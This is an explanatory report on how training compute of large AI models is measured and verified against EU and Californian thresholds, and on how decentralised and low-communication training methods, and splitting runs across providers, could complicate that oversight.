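# Verifying compute use in large AI training runs: decentralised networks, authority records and attestation

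## Why oversight counts training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used that number to decide which models need special scrutiny, and proposals for international treaties rely on it even more heavily. Verifying training compute means checking, from outside, whether a developer's account of its computing is true. It was fairly easy to imagine how to do this when each large model was trained in one large data centre, but it is harder when the same computation can run at many sites, on hardware with many owners.

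### Measuring a training run

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's chips feed text through the model in small units called tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is all the computation that produces or updates the weights, wherever it takes place. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it uses, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

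For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, treats it as the standard formula. The 6 comes from two passes through the model. On the forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, costs about twice as much, so four more. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion training tokens:

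C = 6 × (2.0 × 10¹¹) × (8.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula agrees well with published figures. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta reported. It is still an approximation. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones. The formula also fits reinforcement learning less well. In this later stage of training, the model generates its own attempts at a task and a grader rewards the good ones. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes less compute than a full training step.

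Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the hours of chip time by the speed at which the chips actually worked. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers include an annex on estimating compute, which calls this the "hardware-based" approach and the 6ND method the "architecture-based" approach. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives two of the Commission's examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, as 6ND predicts. Another model, which used 370,000 hours of NVIDIA H100 time, comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing the second total by the time gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, or half the H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

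The hardware method matters for verification because an outsider may be able to check its inputs. Only the developer knows N and D for certain, but chip-hours leave traces in cloud bills and electricity meter readings. If the two methods give very different estimates for the same run, something in the declaration is wrong.

### The thresholds in December 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. The European Union has the lower of the two main thresholds now in force. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text consolidated to 27 July 2026). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it for safety, try to provoke harmful behaviour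 in tests, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Because the count is cumulative, a developer cannot reset it by training in successive stages. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as the amount of compute developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

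The worked example above is just over the European threshold, at 1.008 × 10²⁵. With 8.3 trillion tokens instead of 8.4 trillion, it would be just under. Enforcing a sharp threshold in cases this close requires more precision than outside measurement is likely to provide. A verifier whose estimate is accurate only to within 10% could not tell which side of the threshold this run is on.

California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman's summary, it requires transparency and incident reports, prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. California's threshold is also harder to change than the EU's, which the Commission can amend itself.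 According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope by regulation with an annual report of recommendations. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025).

Both lines have a predecessor in US Executive Order 14110, which was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how cloud providers also had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed would take around 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed.

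The strictest proposal is a treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. According to Rahman, it would ban pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of a run) above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP, and would require monitoring of permitted training from 10²² FLOP upwards. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, would be registered and monitored.

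The table compares the limits on runs with the limits on clusters by converting each threshold into time, using the speed per chip in the Commission's H100 example.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Threshold for one model | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) | 2.4 days | 4 years |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP (duties) | 24 days | 41 years |
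| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP (duties) | 240 days | 410 years |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Ended January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP (reporting) | 240 days | 410 years |

A single cluster at the treaty's registration limit would need four years to reach the amount of training compute the treaty bans, by which time its chips would be old and its model probably out of date. The registration limit is set low to protect that ban, but this works only as long as nobody can join many small clusters into one run.

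### Why a large run was easy to see

Developers have had good reasons to put all their chips in one place. According to Rahman, chips in one cluster can exchange data over very fast links, one team can maintain all the hardware, and shared memory makes the run less vulnerable when a chip fails. This arrangement also helps regulators, because the resulting facility is enormous. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Rahman concludes that nobody can hide a data centre of this size. Grid operators know about such a load years in advance, and satellites can photograph the building and its cooling plant.

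How visible a training run is depends on its scale, though. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to a RAND study cited by Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply.

Chip purchases are the other trace. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments can restrict who buys them and could in principle keep registers of where they go. The United States has restricted purchases through export controls since October 2022. Ansari gives three reasons for overseeing compute, taken from earlier literature: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Data and algorithms are hard to detect, restrict or quantify, since anyone can copy them without leaving a trace. A rule based on compute can also apply before a run begins, because the developer already knows the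 planned N and D, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

Legislators relied on these properties but wrote few checks into the law. Ansari reviews the EU, US and British approaches and finds that all rely on figures that developers report about themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant runs. In effect, the backstop was the visibility of the data centre, because a company that understated its compute would still have had to account for a 100-megawatt building.

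### How well compute tracks capability

Regulators set compute thresholds because they care about what a model can do, and more training compute has usually meant a more capable model. But compute has always been a rough guide to capability. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This estimate is the same for a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8.4 trillion tokens as for one with 20 billion parameters trained on 84 trillion tokens, yet the two models would not be equally capable.

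The bigger problem is that algorithms improve. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's internal record of its models' progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the piece, Kaplan also thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above that amount, even with no limit on its internal research. The same is probably true of models from other developers. Rahman cites an outside estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, which is also under California's threshold.

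According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish warned that a rule based only on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold can miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June. He expected the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. This makes the recommendation more credible than the usual industry comment on thresholds.

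Others have raised the opposite concern, that the threshold is too low. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon cross the existing line. Both concerns are fair. A fixed threshold catches more unremarkable models as chips get cheaper, and misses a growing number of capable ones as algorithms improve. No single figure solves both problems, which is a reason to treat a threshold as a first filter and revise it often.

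One alternative to training compute is pre-training loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits partly on this measure. Kaplan objects that loss misses everything reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's combined index of abilities, where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Loss is also hard to verify because it exists only inside the laboratory, where satellites and electricity meters can't detect it.

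The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute, because small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough for dangerous models, especially if laboratories publish their algorithmic advances. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since would cut that to about 10²⁶.

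Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his point about where the threshold sits seems right. If a frontier model needs 10²⁶ FLOP, or even a tenth of that, a ban at 10²⁴ still has a margin, while a reporting duty at 10²⁶ has none. The margin will shrink as algorithms improve. Kaplan himself still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. Using the size of one run to measure one model is the weak part of this approach, but a developer's total stock of chips still indicates a good deal about what the developer can do.

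### One site, many sites, many owners

Training has also begun to spread beyond single data centres. New "low-communication" methods let groups of chips work for long stretches before exchanging results, so ordinary internet links may be enough to connect them. People often use several terms for these arrangements interchangeably, but the differences matter to anyone who wants to know whom to ask about a run's compute use.

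Kryś and colleagues distinguish *distributed training* from *decentralised training*. In distributed training, one party coordinates the whole run across hardware at physically distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, using several data centres. In decentralised training, many parties contribute hardware and no single party is in control. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents. They note that no training system was yet fully decentralised when they wrote, so INTELLECT-1 only approximates the definition.

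In a *federated network*, which lies between the two, independent organisations compute together while each controls its own hardware and data. Several hospitals might train a shared model without any patient record leaving its hospital, or national laboratories in different countries might pool their machines. Unlike participants in a decentralised network, the members are known and can sign agreements with one another, but it is far from clear which of them is legally responsible for the finished model.

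For oversight, the practical difference is who holds the records. With distributed training, a regulator can demand a full account from one company. In a federation, each operator (the party that owns or runs the hardware at one site) can vouch only for its own share, and someone has to add up the shares. In a decentralised run, there may be no one who knows the total. All these arrangements also make it easier to split a run into parts that each stay below a reporting limit, a practice called *compute structuring*.

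### What a verifier needs to know

Any check on such a run involves a *prover*, which makes a claim about its computing, and a *verifier*, which checks that claim. The prover may be a developer or the operator of one site. The verifier may be a regulator, a treaty body, a rival state or another member of the same network. The two do not fully trust each other, and the prover usually has trade secrets to protect, so it will not hand over its weights and data. Two cryptographic tools help with this.

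A *hash* is a short string that identifies a file. A public procedure computes it from a file of any size, and the result always has the same length, typically 64 characters. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a regulator the hash of its weights today and keep the weights private. If the developer has to show the weights a year later, the regulator can hash them and check that the two hashes match. This use of a hash is called a *commitment*.

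A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer keeps one long number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that message and that nobody has altered it since. This prevents signers from changing their statements later without being noticed, but it doesn't show that the statements are true. An operator can sign a false count of chip-hours as easily as an accurate one, and a thief with a stolen key can sign anything.

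Suppose five organisations in a federation declare the example run from earlier, which trains a 200-billion-parameter model on 8.4 trillion tokens using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a fifth of the work done at each site. A verifier would ask them three questions.

1. What ran? The chips at each site may have done the declared work, or a larger run, or training on different data.
2. Who authorised it? Someone with the right to do so must have permitted this run, at this size, on these machines, and the permission must still have been valid when the work took place.
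3. Is anything missing? A sixth site may have taken part, or one of the five may own chips that appear in no declaration. Hashes and signatures are least useful here, because a file that nobody hashed leaves no gap in the record.

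## How one training run is spread across many sites

Developers already divide every large training run among thousands of chips, even within a single building. The simplest method is *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of each batch, the set of tokens used between two updates. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring buildings in this way, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI.

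A gradient is as long as the model itself, and every group has to send one and receive one at every step. Over an ordinary internet connection this takes far too long. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) starts from a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second and allows ten minutes for each exchange. Half of that capacity goes on sending and half on receiving, and each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, so the largest model that fits has

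N = (60 × 10⁶ × 600) / (2 × 32) ≈ 5.6 × 10⁸

parameters, which Epoch rounds to 600 million. That is a very small model by current standards, and its chips would still stand idle for ten minutes after every update. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, a single exchange would take eight days. Its training took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last around 5,000 years. A 10-gigabit office line would bring that down to about 32 years.

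A company that owns all its sites can get round this by laying its own fibre. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on about 3,000 chips divided between two data centres 1,000 km apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it measured in a single data centre. Epoch AI analysed a much larger hypothetical case of 23 sites in the eastern United States that together draw 10 gigawatts. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable. Even so, the 4,800 km network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The model would be just as good, because the sites would compute the same updates as a single cluster. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reported that the industry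 is already moving in this direction.

Few organisations can afford such a network. Prime Intellect says links between scattered sites run at 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second, compared with up to 800 gigabits per second inside a cluster. On the slowest links, developers have to change the training method.

### Exchanging updates less often

Most training over the internet builds on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything with the others. Each site's self-contained group of chips is a *node*. A round of training has five steps:

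1. Every node receives a copy of the current weights and has its own share of the training data.
2. Each node trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference sums up everything it did in those H steps.
4. The nodes average their differences.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses the average to update the old weights, and every node starts the next round from the result.

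With M nodes, and θ standing for the weights, steps 3 to 5 are:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Suppose one weight starts the round at 1.00 and four nodes finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The average decrease is 0.09, so simple averaging would set the new weight to 0.91. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling drops somewhat further. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than simple averaging.

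The message is still as long as the model, but the nodes send it only once every H steps. In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, where lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of compute reached 15.30 and exchanged 500 times as much data. Doing all eight nodes' updates one after another reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Waiting longer between exchanges also raised perplexity, which was 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50.

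Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with H = 30 in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight nodes, the final loss was 3.9% higher than under data parallelism for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was slightly lower than under data parallelism with two nodes and 0.3% higher with four.

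Because loss falls slowly as compute rises, making up a one per cent difference in loss takes a lot of extra training. Epoch AI interprets these results as showing that going from one node to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. Converting the losses with Charles and colleagues' fitted curve gives a factor of about 2.3 for the smallest model and 1.3 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, so 1.5 seems fair and may overstate the reduction for large models.

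Epoch also extrapolates the pattern to 10,000 nodes, where a run would need about six times the compute of a centralised one. This estimate is much less certain, because Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight nodes. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 64 nodes, each adding its own compute, but using eight times the compute of the eight-node run lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This may be partly because such a small model had little left to gain from more data.

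DiLoCo alone doesn't reduce bandwidth requirements enough to train large models over a home connection. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters. Keeping the chips busy only half the time required 126.5 gigabits per second between sites with data parallelism, and 2 gigabits per second with DiLoCo at H = 100. The lower figure is still more than 30 times a typical home upload speed.

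### Compressing the updates

The nodes can also shrink each message. *Quantisation* stores every number in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 where the usual format takes 32. *Sparsification* sends only the largest changes and leaves out the rest. If the nodes simply discarded the rest, many small but steady changes would never reach the shared model, so they use *error feedback*: each node keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next round's change. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the version that they used for a model with 72 billion parameters:

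sent = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

e_new = βe + Δ − sent

Here Δ is the node's change from this round and e is its store of unsent changes. Top-k picks out the largest values, Q quantises them, and β, set at 0.95, gradually shrinks old unsent changes. Suppose training changes one weight by 0.3 in every round, and only values above 1.0 are large enough to send. The node's total for that weight is 0.30 after one round, 0.59 after two and 0.86 after three. In the fourth round the total reaches 1.11 and the node sends it, so most of the change arrives, but late.

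The method divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. An uncompressed block, at 32 bits per value, would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

The effect of compression on model quality is less clear. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) found in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that sending 4-bit numbers did no measurable harm, but that setting some of the values to zero made the model significantly worse. Lidin and colleagues, however, report that their sparse method beats uncompressed DiLoCo. The most likely explanation for the difference is error feedback, which Douillard and colleagues do not mention in describing their test. Epoch AI thinks the combined loss of quality from these techniques looks modest so far, but notes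 that many of them remain untested at scale or in combination.

### Training while the data travels

In basic DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo removes most of that wait. It splits the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises one fragment at a time, which lowers the peak load on the network. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend the shared version into their own when it arrives. The shared version is a few steps out of date by then, but Douillard and colleagues found that a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

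A further experiment combined this with 4-bit updates to train a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. The nodes exchanged 11 terabytes, where data parallelism would have exchanged 4,418. On a one-gigabit line, the run would take just under 9 hours instead of 1,097, and the final loss was the same. But the experiment used only two nodes, so it is weak evidence about the penalty for using many. Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, drops the requirement that all nodes agree exactly after an exchange, which makes delays and failed connections less harmful.

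In both DiLoCo and its streaming version, one slow or broken node can hold up all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) addresses this by having each node report its progress to a central program, which merges the weights of whichever nodes are ready. Nodes that have processed more tokens count for more in the merge. A node that breaks down misses some rounds and catches up later.

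*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled nodes still spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a version of data parallelism that can drop failed chips and continue. Test scores were about the same. The paper also describes a real run in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, speeds that existing connections between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

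Decoupling also makes a run harder to describe to a verifier, because the system can mix chips of different generations and can add spare machines partway through and release them later. An operator's declared list of machines could therefore be out of date within a day. In one experiment, which simulated a day-and-night cycle, the number of nodes rose from 4 to 16 and fell back again, and the run finished in 62% of the usual time.

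### Dividing the model itself

All the methods so far require each node to hold the whole model. By Douillard and colleagues' figures, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1,100 gigabytes of memory for its weights and the optimiser's running averages, while a single H100 has 80 gigabytes.

The alternative is to give each node only some of the model's layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The first node runs a batch through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next node, and so on through the stack. Gradients then travel back through the nodes in reverse order. This arrangement works better for larger models. Epoch AI explains that doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between nodes but quadruples the computation, so the chips are idle for a smaller share of the time.

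The start-up Pluralis has taken the splitting of a model's layers across sites furthest. It compresses the activations by a factor of up to 100, and has trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this method and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers. Splitting the layers does not in itself change the result of training, so any loss of quality comes from the compression. The arrangement is fragile because training cannot continue if nobody online holds a particular set of layers. It also lets people contribute to a model without having a complete copy of it.

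### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Pre-training nodes have to keep merging their weights, but much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at a task, and the machines that do this don't need to exchange anything with one another. They download the current weights and send back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is a few tens of kilobytes, which any home connection can upload in a moment. The weights are much bigger, about 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, but they only have to be sent one way and can arrive late. Epoch AI reports that developers often use attempts from a version of the model that is two to five updates old. Using older weights takes some extra computation, because the trainer has to run the attempts through the current weights again, and the attempts come from a slightly worse model.

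Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system of this kind on home computers. The Macs join and leave during the run, and their connections stall without warning, but no Mac depends on another. The trainer runs in one central cluster, which holds the authoritative copy of the weights. This matters for oversight because, unlike in decentralised pre-training, one operator can still account for the run.

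The largest decentralised run of this type that Epoch AI found is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes helped to further train QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that gave no training signal. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

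### The runs so far

Covenant-72B was the largest pre-training run across the public internet when Lidin and colleagues published their report in March 2026. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models from ordinary data centres. The scores come from that report, and the compute figures come from the 6ND formula. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and HellaSwag is a test of choosing the right ending to a short passage.

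| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 approved nodes | 10 billion | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet, approved nodes | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.5% | 82.9% |
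| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.6% | 84.3% |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates, on at most 112 H100s. Its nodes computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronising, so they were training 82% of the time. Epoch AI puts the synchronisation at 7 minutes. It estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which dates from the same period and used a similar amount of compute. If that is right, spreading the run over the internet did little to reduce the model's capability. Consilience did far worse, scoring no better than guessing on MMLU.

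Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence so far that the method works at a larger scale. Its developer, Covenant AI, let anyone with suitable hardware join without approval and rewarded participants through a blockchain. A validator program scored the contributions and chose which to use. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 per round. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

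Participation was open to anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are data-centre chips rather than the kind found in a gaming computer. Lidin and colleagues assume that no node exceeded 110 megabits per second up and 500 down, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. Even after 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes to upload at that speed. Downloading 19 such updates from the other nodes would take about ten minutes. Either the real links were faster or the 70 seconds leaves out part of the transfer. The result still stands, but it is weak evidence that a run of this size could work over home connections.

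Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, a data-centre model, with a little over half the compute, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and training data has improved since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, so it can't show how much quality the run lost by being spread out. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Open participation also meant that the developers had to extend the training schedule when too few participants turned up, in order to reach their planned number of tokens.

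### How far volunteer networks could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralised runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years.

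Both trends are open to doubt. Compute rose eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence, but 20-fold growth is much easier to achieve from a tiny base. The frontier may also be closer than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at most about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B.

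Epoch AI expects the supply of chips to limit these networks more than bandwidth will. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, trained at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Epoch counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100), while the largest single data centres hold about 300,000. Most of the world's AI chips have owners with other uses for them, so Epoch looks at two precedents to judge how many a network could realistically attract.

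Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This estimate is probably too high, because training does not split into independent jobs as protein simulations do. With Epoch's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes, the run would be equivalent to one of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data centre.

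The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose network contains roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin seems the better guide to what is possible, since it pays its participants, as Covenant AI does, while Folding@home relied on volunteers. But it is also the more speculative comparison, because nobody knows whether training a shared model could pay as well as mining.

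From these two cases Epoch concludes that today's largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. With longer training times, this would allow runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those at the end of 2025. Epoch still doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up with the frontier this decade, but they could become large enough to matter legally well before they catch up. A run 50 times the size of Covenant-72B would use 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the European threshold.

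## Whether a dispersed network could escape compute thresholds

A developer that spreads a training run over many sites has the same legal duties as before. The European and Californian thresholds count the computation behind a model wherever the chips happen to be. What changes is whether a regulator would learn of the run, and whether it could find anyone to hold responsible. A different rule fails in each of three cases:

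- One customer rents chips from several cloud providers. Each provider sees only its own share, so a duty on providers to report large jobs fails.
- One rich developer installs its own chips at many small sites. A register of large clusters fails, because every site is too small to have to register.
- Many people lend chips to an open network that nobody controls. The run may be public knowledge, but a duty on the developer fails if there is no developer to name.

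### Splitting a run between cloud providers

Compute structuring means splitting a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a compute threshold. It resembles the financial crime of structuring, in which people split a large sum of cash into smaller deposits because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Financial structuring is illegal even if the money is clean. Ansari cites a RAND model that treats the training of BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP.

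In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) distinguish three main forms of structuring. In *sequential* structuring, the customer stops training before reaching the limit and moves the partly trained weights to another account or provider. This adds paperwork but needs no new training method. In *parallel* structuring, several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. This used to be impractical over slow connections. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication training has made it much more feasible, though they are unsure how many developers would try it. In *masking*, the customer makes a training job look like another kind of work, such as a weather simulation.

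Developers could avoid rules that apply only to large customers by splitting a training run among several providers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discussed this problem in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have made data centres check a customer's identity only when the customer rented enough compute to train a model the bill covered, so anyone who wanted to avoid the check would have known exactly how small to make each part of the run. The objection is sound for any rule applied to each provider separately. Lowering the limit forces the evader to use more parts, but it also brings in many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

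Governments deal with the banking version by combining reports from different banks, and Seferis and Fist propose the same for compute. Their scheme works in four steps:

1. Each provider flags any job that could be training, judging by its total operations, its speed and the capacity of the links between machines. The limit for total operations is far below the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest 10²⁴.
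2. A central body adds up a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If a total is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

The scheme allows false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months. They count the scheme as a success if a developer can evade detection only by stretching the run to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

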